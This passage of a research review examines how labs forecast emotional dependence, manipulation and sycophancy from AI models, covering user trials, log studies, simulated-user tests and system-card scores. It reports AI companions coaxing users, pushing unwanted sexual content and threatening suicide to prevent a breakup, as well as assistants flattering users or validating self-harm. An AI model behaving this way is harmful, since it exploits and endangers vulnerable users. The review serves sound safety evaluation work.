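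Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, went further by controlling how much relationship-seeking behavior the model displayed, such as joking, claiming feelings or showing an interest in the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to this behavior. Adding it made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. This gave them five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), like the doses in a drug trial.

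In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the model could use their earlier chats.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. They never found the warm versions more helpful overall. A lab that relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much users would keep liking a warm model. Kirk and colleagues make the same criticism of the short-term ratings that developers use for training.

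Attachment developed differently. Users of the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended. Sadness grew in every group during the month, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A two-week trial would have missed this late increase, as would a trial that never took the model away. OpenAI could have learned something about the protest over GPT-4o from a trial that included users' final day of access.

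In Kirk's study, four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health, and the feeling of being understood declined in every group. That decline conflicts with the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in which participants felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic assistant. That assistant agreed with people, while Kirk's warm versions tried to befriend them, and the effects of agreement and friendliness may wear off at different speeds.

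The month-long trials also seem to conflict on personal conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, personal topics tended to reduce dependence. The trials used different comparison groups and questions. For example, Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the model's advice as reliance, and people have more reason to do that after discussing their own lives. A lab therefore needs to decide which kind of dependence it means before it can forecast even the direction of an effect.

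### Processes that take longer than a month

Interviews can cover much longer periods, although they rely on what people remember and choose to tell. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats, so the researchers could check some accounts against what the companion wrote.

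In these accounts, the companion first created intimacy by raising the emotional intensity and adapting closely to the user's point of view. It also claimed to need care, presented itself as always available and kept coaxing the user to continue. Some companions pushed sexual content on users who did not want it, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), based partly on 15 interviews, describes a similar progression from initiation through escalation to bonding. Users found emotional validation and practised social situations with the companion, but risked relying on it too much.

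The pleas and the coaxing resemble the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested, so their experiment had identified the right kind of tactic. But participants met it only once, from a companion they had known for 15 minutes. Guilt played no measurable part in the experiment, as the researchers had expected, because it usually requires an established relationship. Someone who has spent months looking after a companion's supposed needs may feel guilty when it makes the same plea.

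Interviews cannot measure how common a behavior is among users. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so their participants were probably more involved than most users. Such studies are useful to a lab because they describe a sequence of events, which a tester can turn into a long test conversation.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users at the start, but only 439 answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. Participants chose whether to keep a companion, so those whose lives were getting worse may have been more likely to continue. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing participants,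 but the correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

### How many users show signs of dependence?

After launch, a lab can look for dependence in its own records. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They had a model rate each relevant conversation for "reliance and dependency" on a four-step scale. At the moderate level, the user has difficulty functioning without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable. At the severe level, the user cannot function without it, and might write "I can't get through my day without you".

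Anthropic's summary of the study reports severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and mild reliance in about 1 in 150. Severe attachment, where a user's sense of self is bound up with the AI, appeared in about 1 in 1,200. These ratings are based on what people write, so someone who relies on Claude without mentioning it counts as having no problem, and someone who exaggerates may count as severe. In the validation test, over 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's, but one step can separate moderate from severe.

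OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for heightened attachment is a share of weekly users, so it is hard to compare with a rate per conversation. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each, and ten of the 10,000 conversations show attachment. The rate per conversation is 0.1%, but the share of users who are attached could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all ten conversations come from one person, to 1%, if they come from ten people. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so their data cannot show whether the attachment is concentrated in a few users or spread across many.

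Figures for companion apps are much higher. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (*From Reliance to Overreliance*, 2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role play. They looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's independence. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in 9.8% of the users' messages. Observable harm was less common, and no single behaviour consistently predicted it.

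| Who or what the researchers counted | Sign they looked for | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in a week | Possible heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| Claude conversations | Severe attachment | 0.08% |
| Claude conversations | Severe reliance or dependency | 0.04% |
| Donated companion conversations | At least one overreliance behaviour | 63.2% |
| Donated companion conversations | Observable harm | 10.5% |

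These figures differ by a factor of more than 1,000, mainly because they measure different things. Users of a companion app come for a relationship, and a donated conversation can cover months, which leaves more time for at least one sign to appear. A lab that forecasts "the rate of dependence" must specify the sign, the unit and the period. Otherwise, it can later pick whichever figure matches its forecast.

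Records can also show change over time. Claude's ordinary conversations are deleted too soon to show this, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share showed moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of vulnerability, attachment and reliance also became more common.

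Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the increase began, but it continued gradually over several months, which does not fit a sudden effect of new models. It also appeared within individual high-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain it. The researchers could not tell whether people had become more willing to confide in Claude or whether different people were leaving ratings. A randomised comparison of the old and new models would have separated the models' effect from changes in the users, which no number of conversation records can do alone.

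### Which studies fit before a launch?

Short experiments are easy to fit in before a launch. De Freitas and colleagues ran their farewell experiment in a single day. DeepMind reported its first results for Gemini 3 Pro in the documents released with the model in November 2025, but the counts of tactics and the detailed comparisons between subjects and countries didn't follow until March 2026.

A four-week trial is harder to fit in before launch. At GPT-4o's pace of one major update every ten weeks, the conversations alone take up 40% of the time between updates. The lab also has to recruit participants, analyse the data and leave the model unchanged throughout, although developers often adjust models until shortly before release. A year-long study can only inform later models.

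The work of Kirk and colleagues suggests a way round this. Their trial shows how much attachment each dose of warmth produces, so a lab could measure a new model's warmth with an automated test and read the expected attachment off the curve, without a new trial. The researchers have already measured the warmth of 100 models by having GPT-4.1 score each model's replies to 100 prompts. Relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025. The median model released in 2025 was as warm as Llama with a dose of +0.28.

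Attachment was highest at moderate doses and lower at the warmest setting, so a lab can't assume that a slightly less warm model is always safer. The curve also comes from one model tested with British adults, and nobody has yet shown that a different model with the same score has the same effect. To test the method, a lab would need to use the curve to predict the result of a new four-week trial and then run the trial.

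These studies are also too small to reliably measure rare outcomes such as heightened attachment. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show it. If the same rate applied to the participants, the main trial by Kirk and colleagues would have included about three such people, and all nine DeepMind studies together about 15. Averages over such groups therefore describe ordinary users. A lab would need nearly 16,000 people for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate to 0.30%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

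A lab could instead recruit people at higher risk. In a group where 5% would normally show the effect, about 430 people per version would be enough to detect a doubling. But the lab would then be giving vulnerable people a model it suspects may harm them, which an ethics board might allow only with close supervision and a way to stop early. Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and fictitious supplements because of the same concern. People may be easier to sway when little is at stake than when they risk their savings, but the direction of this error is unclear.

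Short studies also end before people discover how a conversation has harmed them. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially harmful conversations highly, but ratings fell below average when the transcript showed that Claude had actually distorted a user's judgment or actions, for example when the user regretted sending a message Claude had written. A questionnaire at the end of a session would record the user's approval before any such regret set in. Even a later questionnaire might miss false beliefs, because users who had adopted them and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations highly.

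Payment also hides signs of dependence, such as returning to the assistant despite meaning to stop, or talking to it instead of a friend. Participants who must talk with a model every weekday to earn their fee are not choosing to return. Labs could let them stop without losing money and record who carries on, or keep the model available after the last payment. Either change would make a trial more like ordinary use, but the people who carried on would no longer be a random group, so the lab would face the same problem as with the heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The lab could still compare how many people carried on with each version, because it had assigned the versions at random.

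## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

A lab can have a language model play the user, which avoids the delay of a long trial and the risk to its participants. The lab can then repeat thousands of conversations for every new version of the assistant, including ones that no ethics board would allow with real people, such as a suicidal person talking to an assistant instructed not to suggest professional help. But the results are only useful if the simulated user writes roughly what a real one would.

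### How a simulated conversation works

The tester first writes a persona, a short description of who the user is, what they want and how they write. It might describe someone who broke up with a partner last month, talks to the assistant every night and wants to hear that it would miss them. A language model, the simulator, uses the persona to write an opening message and then converses with the assistant under test for a set number of turns. Another model, the judge, checks the assistant's replies against a definition of the behaviour the lab is looking for.

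OpenAI introduced tests of this kind for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm shortly before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI calls them dynamic because the conversation changes with the model's replies. Its standard tests use a fixed dialogue and grade only the model's final reply, while the dynamic tests measure the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Suppose a model sends 20 replies and tells a lonely user in the twelfth that they don't need their friends, but its other 19 replies comply. It would pass a test of the final reply but score 95% on the dynamic test.

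The percentage of messages that comply does not show how the failures are spread across conversations. If 99% of a model's messages comply and the failures are scattered at random, about 18% of twenty-reply conversations will contain at least one failure. If the failures are concentrated, every reply may fail in 1% of conversations, which would probably be worse for the people in them. A lab forecasting dependence therefore also needs scores for whole conversations.

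Dynamic tests also make models harder to compare, because each model influences what the simulated user writes next. One model may do worse because its conversations happened to get harder, so the lab has to run each persona several times. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than earlier models on all the dynamic mental health tests. OpenAI describes its simulated users as realistic but adversarial, so the results, like those of its adaptive jailbreak tests, are better for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use.

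### Which users are at risk?

Simulated users can also help a lab predict when an assistant will fail. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined each of five psychiatric vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, permission to do something risky, or closeness with the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting personas three times with each of nine assistants, for up to ten turns. The personas could not ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so the test measured how the assistants handled less obvious dangers.

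A judge model rated the 810 conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 psychiatric risks, including reinforcing delusions and inviting dependence. The assistants' behaviour was most worrying with users who had psychosis or mania and least worrying with those who had OCD. The ratings also depended on the combination of vulnerability and request. Users with OCD received few worrying replies unless they wanted closeness or help with a risky plan. The assistants did particularly badly when depressed users romanticised their suffering, when manic users played down their symptoms, and when users with psychosis sought closeness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average risk and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models.

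Risk tended to build up over several turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that an assistant's habits that help in most conversations can sustain an illness. For example, someone with OCD might ask whether touching a door handle has contaminated them. If the assistant reassures them, they feel relief, which encourages them to ask again.

A trial with patients would need 30 separate groups to cover the same combinations, but three conversations per persona are too few to show much about how one assistant treats one kind of user. The researchers checked the judge more thoroughly than the simulated users. Scores from two judge models had a correlation of 0.9, and the automated ratings almost perfectly separated conversations chosen as clear examples of high and low risk. These checks do not show that a person in a manic phase would write what Claude wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every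 user in the test and also ranked as the safest assistant, so a lab should repeat the comparison with a different model playing the users before relying on the ranking.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

The simplest way to check realism is to ask people whether a conversation looks real. *CompanionSim* (2026) uses a five-point scale from "fake" to "natural" to compare simulated conversations with 70 real ones. But raters need to know what real conversations look like. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, points out that clinicians may be most familiar with therapy sessions, while people usually write to chatbots much more directly.

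Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* that even good raters can miss a problem if they look at one conversation at a time. Any one polite, patient user is believable, so raters might not notice that an unrealistic number of the simulated users are polite and patient. Liu and colleagues therefore compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use, and concluded that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

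Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave people and simulators the same work. They had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight. Then 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same AI customer-service agent. For each behaviour, the researchers compared its rate among simulated users (M) with its rate among people (H):

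100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two rates are identical. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The researchers combined such scores with measures of whether the agent succeeded about as often with simulated users as with people and whether the simulators rated it as people did. The best simulator on the resulting index, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

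The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and seldom accused the agent of anything, while a real participant might write "This is ridiculous". This made the tasks easier for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of them with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. When the researchers used their findings to write a more human persona for GPT-5 mini, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

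In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 online shopping tasks and grouped the tasks by how often the agent, GPT-4o, had succeeded with a simulated user. For American participants, the success rates with real and simulated users differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Chance may explain part of this last gap, because the researchers ran each simulated task only five times, and an agent with a 30% chance of success would fail all five runs about 17% of the time.

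The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indians. A lab that tested only with simulated users would therefore have made its worst forecasts for groups that the agent also served less well.

### From customer service to emotional conversations

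Both studies deal with customer service, where the user has a specific task and the test has a correct outcome. Their participants were playing a role, so they may have been more patient than customers who had lost their own money. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations.

The same faults could distort a mental health test in either direction. A simulated user who describes every symptom clearly in the first message makes the danger easy to recognise, whereas a real person may mention in passing that they haven't slept much, so the test would make the assistant look safer than it is. But a simulator told to press the assistant for ten turns may be more persistent than most distressed people, which would make the assistant look more dangerous than it is. A lab that doesn't know which error is larger can't correct the result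 by a fixed amount.

Evidence from ordinary conversations is more relevant to sycophancy. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), Huang took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Simulators received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next message, which Huang compared with the user's own. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

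The simulator was responding instead to whether the assistant's position was correct, as rated by a judge model. The next table gives the share of replies that pushed back in each case.

| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
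| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mainly defended their opinions, while GPT-6 Luna, playing those users, mainly corrected errors, even when its own character held the mistaken belief. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was wrong.

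A simulated user like GPT-6 Luna applies pressure mostly when the assistant is wrong and should give in. This matters for any test of whether an assistant gives in to pressure, because the harder case is a user who is mistaken and keeps insisting, as happens with delusions. A lab can use a persona to instruct the simulator to hold on to a false belief, but it should check that the simulator still does so after twenty turns.

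Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, came closer to people in how much more they pushed back after a challenge than after an endorsement. But both pushed back far more often overall than people did, and Sonnet pushed back after 50% of challenges. Showing GPT-6 Luna real replies from similar situations brought its overall rate closer to people's, but it still pushed back about as often after endorsements as after challenges. The exact percentages are uncertain because Huang used language models to label the conversations, and a second judge model agreed only moderately about which positions were correct.

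### How much depends on the simulator

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues simulated 23,400 conversations to study when users treat an assistant as having a mind, for example by asking what it thinks or confiding a secret. People who do this are more prone to emotional dependence. The researchers gave the simulated users one of 13 characteristics and measured how much it raised the share of messages that treated the assistant this way.

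Attachment anxiety, a fear of abandonment combined with a need for closeness, had the largest average effect, at 13.4 percentage points. But the effect was 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. A lab's conclusion about whether anxious users need special protection would therefore have depended on which model it used to simulate them.

The overall share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% depending on the simulator, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% depending on the assistant. A pre-launch test is meant to measure the assistant, yet the choice of simulator made about eleven times as much difference. A lab that changes its simulator between two launches could easily mistake the resulting difference for a change in its assistant.

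Simulated users also barely reacted to flattery. When Yan and colleagues told the assistants to be sycophantic, the share of messages in which the assistants presented themselves as having a mind rose by 15.2 percentage points, but the corresponding share of simulated users' messages rose by only 1.0. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, real people responded more strongly to an agreeable assistant, although that study measured other effects. Yan and colleagues warn against taking their result as evidence that sycophantic assistants are safe for people.

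Another comparison suggests the same weakness in simulated users. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, tested identically configured AI agents with simulated users and with people when the agent's goals partly conflicted with the user's. According to Yan and colleagues, the AI's characteristics mattered much more with people than with simulated users. If the same is true of manipulation, tests that measure harm by simulated users' reactions will underestimate that harm.

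In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) show how a simulation can also exaggerate harm. They simulated a class of 20 students who could take their worries to friends or an AI counsellor over 50 days. Each student had a dependence score between 0 and 1, which was also the probability that the student would choose the AI when stressed. After each consultation, an evaluator model determined how much to change the score based on the exchange.

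Once a student's score reached 0.40, the program always sent the counsellor the same message, in which the student said that nobody in class understood them and that they felt calmest when chatting with the AI. The evaluator also saw a label that called it a "dependence" message. When the counsellor had instructions to affirm everything, the evaluator added about 0.42 to the score each time, so a student could go from 0.40 to the maximum in two consultations. The higher score also made the next consultation more likely. Nine of the 20 students ended at the maximum.

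Tamai and Dan repeated the simulation in ten different classrooms, and the affirming counsellor raised average dependence in all of them. This shows that the program gives consistent results, but all ten classrooms used the same message and evaluator. When they cut every change the evaluator made to 30% of its size in one classroom, dependence still rose, but the affirming counsellor increased stress instead of reducing it. They attribute most of the rise in dependence to the evaluator's additions and state that the scores do not measure effects on people.

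A simulated student's dependence is just a number that a program raises, but the assistant's replies are real output from the model that a lab intends to release. Simulated users are therefore better suited to measuring how often a model behaves manipulatively (its propensity) than how much that behaviour influences people (its efficacy). To forecast harm, a lab also needs evidence that the behaviour affects real users.

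### A simulated test checked against 1,101 people

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) provided such evidence in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They measured how often assistants show 14 behaviours that make them seem human, including claiming to have feelings or a body, expressing empathy and validating the user. They wrote 960 opening messages for situations ranging from friendship to planning a trip, and Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user for five turns with each of four assistants. Three judge models from different companies looked for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted if at least two judges found it. For the remaining one, the use of words like "I", the researchers simply counted the words.

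Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening exchange in at least half of the conversations where they occurred. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried other simulators and personas on some of the assistants, the ranking of the main categories of behaviour by frequency stayed the same. This is more reassuring than the results of Yan and colleagues, perhaps because Ibrahim and colleagues graded only the assistant's messages.

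They then tested whether the automated scores predicted how people would see an assistant. They instructed one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show many of the behaviours and another to show few, and the automated test confirmed a large difference. Then 1,101 people each talked with one of the two versions for 10 to 20 minutes. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.411, which means that a randomly chosen user of the first version would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

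Participants also described the chatbot in their own words, and a program estimated whether each description better fitted a person or a thing. The median description of the first version was four times as likely to fit a person as a thing, compared with three times for the second. This measure is useful because it does not rely on asking participants directly how human the chatbot seemed.

The automated test therefore correctly predicted the direction of an effect on real people. But this was easy to predict because the researchers had deliberately made the two versions very different. The four ordinary assistants had similar profiles, and the experiment does not show that the test could predict which of them people would find more human. The experiment also measured how people saw the assistant after one conversation, and someone can find a chatbot human-like without becoming dependent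 on it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing models broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A lab could use the same approach for the harder question of emotional reliance, beginning with the five versions of Llama that Kirk and colleagues tested on people for four weeks. It would run its simulated conversations on all five and check whether the scores ranked them in the same order as people's attachment did. A test that only counted warm phrases would fail this check, because the warmest version did not produce the most attachment.

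## Do the safety scores published at launch match what happens afterwards?

The safety scores in a system card implicitly predict how a model will behave in use. If a new model scores higher than its predecessor on a test for emotional reliance, readers will expect it to encourage less unhealthy attachment after launch. Checking this requires measuring the same behaviour in live conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is unusually useful because it includes both test scores and measurements from live conversations.

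### How a lab builds a benchmark from past failures

A safety test stops being informative when nearly every model passes it. OpenAI's older tests of disallowed content were close to that point, so the company built a harder set from real ChatGPT conversations that its models were not yet handling well. These conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from past models. The model being tested writes the next reply, which passes if a grading model finds nothing in it that OpenAI's policies forbid.

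OpenAI created its benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health for the GPT-5 update of 3 October 2025, which it prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. The mental health benchmark covers conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the October version, and the mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

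Failures therefore fell by 95% on emotional reliance and by 90% on mental health. OpenAI estimates more broadly that the update reduced replies that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. This estimate uses a stricter standard, because a reply can be poor without being forbidden. Even so, a benchmark like this probably exaggerates progress, because OpenAI chose conversations that existing models had handled badly. Newer models have the same advantage on jailbreak prompts designed to defeat older ones.

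A score of 0.273 also doesn't mean that the August version failed 73% of users who showed signs of psychosis. The prevalence of bad replies depends on three quantities:

prevalence = h × e₁ + (1 − h) × e₂

Here h is the share of all replies that come in conversations as hard as those in the benchmark, e₁ is the model's error rate in those conversations, and e₂ is its error rate in all others. The benchmark measures only e₁. An e₁ of 73% adds less than one bad reply per 100,000 if one reply in 100,000 comes in a conversation that hard, but 73 per 100,000 if one in 1,000 does.

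### Offline scores beside live results

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which is more conversational, and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons for longer, in November 2025. During its A/B tests, the company measured how often each model gave undesired replies in sensitive conversations. It described these live results but didn't publish the rates. The table lists the older version's offline score first, which for Instant is the score of the October update.

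| Subject and version | Offline scores | Offline direction | Live direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 0.812, 0.785 | Worse | Better, high confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 0.986, 0.945 | Worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Mental health, Thinking | 0.466, 0.684 | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, Instant | 0.944, 0.883 | Worse | Slightly better, low confidence |

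The directions matched in two of the four comparisons, which is no better than chance. The self-harm results add no further matches. Thinking's offline scores fell by 0.001 on users' stated intent and 0.029 on requests for instructions, but its live results improved. Instant's offline scores rose slightly, but its live results were neutral.

These mismatches are weak evidence against the benchmarks, because OpenAI had low confidence in all but one of the live results. The exception is Thinking's result on emotional reliance, which clearly improved in live use even though the offline score fell.

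That fall may have been due to chance. OpenAI does not state how many conversations the benchmark contains. If there were 500 and the two models' errors were independent, the 2.7-point difference between 0.812 and 0.785 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

Both results could also be right. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 replies come in conversations as hard as those in the benchmark. At the published error rates, an average of 1.9 of those 10 replies would be bad with the older model and 2.2 with the newer one. If the older model also gave one bad reply in the remaining 99,990 and the newer one only 0.2, the total would fall from 2.9 to 2.4 per 100,000, even though the benchmark score got worse.

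The benchmark conversations also begin after an older model has behaved badly. In live use, GPT-5.1 writes the earlier replies itself and may keep the conversation from reaching that point, which the benchmark can't measure.

A large difference in launch scores may predict which model will do better in live use more reliably than a small one, though only one comparison suggests this. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 and the August version 0.688, and GPT-5.1 Instant also did better in live use.

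Instant's two offline scores declined only slightly, as OpenAI says, but its failure rate roughly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%, and doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%. When a model's score is already close to perfect, the share of replies that fail is a more useful measure.

### How large does a live trial have to be?

OpenAI explains the wide error bars on its live results by the rarity of bad replies and the small size of its A/B tests. Suppose that an old model gives 10 bad replies per 100,000 turns and a new one gives 20. In a trial of 10,000 turns with each model, the lab should expect one bad reply from the old model and two from the new one. If bad replies occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing exactly k of them when the average is m is:

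P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

The new model averages two bad replies, so it has a 14% chance of giving none. Although it is really twice as bad as the old model, adding up all the possible pairs of counts shows that it looks worse in 61% of trials, equal in 21% and better in 18%.

The next table shows how this changes with the size of the trial. The last column uses the usual 5% level of significance.

| Turns with each model | Expected bad replies, old and new | Chance that the new model looks worse | Chance that the difference is significant |
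|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 and 2 | 61% | Under 1% |
| 100,000 | 10 and 20 | 96% | About 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 and 200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The lab needs about 235,000 turns with each model to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and more if bad replies come in clusters. One person in a crisis might receive twenty bad replies in an evening, and that conversation alone could determine the result.

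The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's one high-confidence result. If the groups were equal in size and OpenAI used the 5% significance level, the older Thinking model must have given at least six bad replies, even if GPT-5.1 gave none. Five against none would not be enough, because two equally good models would produce a split that extreme about 6% of the time.

A trial large enough to detect a harm also exposes users to it. With 235,000 turns, the lab in the example would expect 47 bad replies from the new model. OpenAI uses its post-launch measurements to decide whether it needs further safeguards, such as sending sensitive conversations to a safer model.

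### Anthropic's tests on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for four Claude models on tests of increasing difficulty. In the simplest test on suicide and self-harm, the model receives a single message, such as one from a person in crisis asking about methods. The multi-turn test checks how the model responds as the user shares more. A good response might ask a clarifying question or say where to get help, without being overbearing.

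In the hardest test, Anthropic takes real conversations that users shared through its feedback button and has the new model continue them from the middle. An older Claude model wrote the earlier replies, sometimes badly, and the new model processes them as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The score therefore measures how well the model recovers from a bad start, as it does with OpenAI's hard prompts.

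The table gives the share of appropriate responses, where Anthropic reported it.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Suicide and self-harm, multi-turn | 56% | 86% | 78% | – |
| Suicide and self-harm, continued conversation | 36% | 91% | 73% | – |
| Sycophancy, continued conversation | – | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

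The models' scores barely differ on the single-message test, where Opus 4.1 scored 97.2%, slightly below its successors. But Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in only 56% of the multi-turn scenarios, so its single-message score would have been a very poor predictor of its behaviour in long conversations.

Anthropic also tests for sycophancy with an automated audit in which a simulated user talks with the model for dozens of exchanges. The three 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on this audit, where lower is better. But when Opus 4.5 continued older conversations, it corrected course only 10% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select the conversations for inappropriate replies, so some may have needed no correction.

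Anthropic believes the difference between the Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scores reflects a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which can feel excessive to users, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A similar trade-off might explain why OpenAI's more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant scored worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though OpenAI gives no cause.

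### When the system prompt does much of the work

Anthropic ran the December tests without a system prompt, to see how the model behaves by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, also gives results with a near-final version of the prompt for claude.ai, the company's chat service. Another Claude model played the user. The table shows the share of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout.

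| Model | Without a system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 100% |

On single messages, all four models scored at least 98.8% even without the prompt. In longer conversations, the prompt made a difference of 21 to 42 percentage points. Other companies build products on Claude with their own instructions, or with none, so the claude.ai score doesn't predict results for people who use those products. Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards if their users may be in distress.

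The tests found some weaknesses before users could. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with this largely by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and planned to correct it through training in later models. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 60%, which was not clearly better than Fable 5's score.

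Anthropic's experts also read the Fable 5.1 conversations and found a problem that the percentage could not show. The model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or confirmed a user's fears about seeking help, although it always discouraged self-harm and recommended human support in the same reply. The experts correctly forecast this kind of failure early enough for Anthropic to add instructions to the prompt before launch, which partly solved the problem. The mental health results include no rates from live traffic, so readers cannot tell how well the new instructions work with real users.

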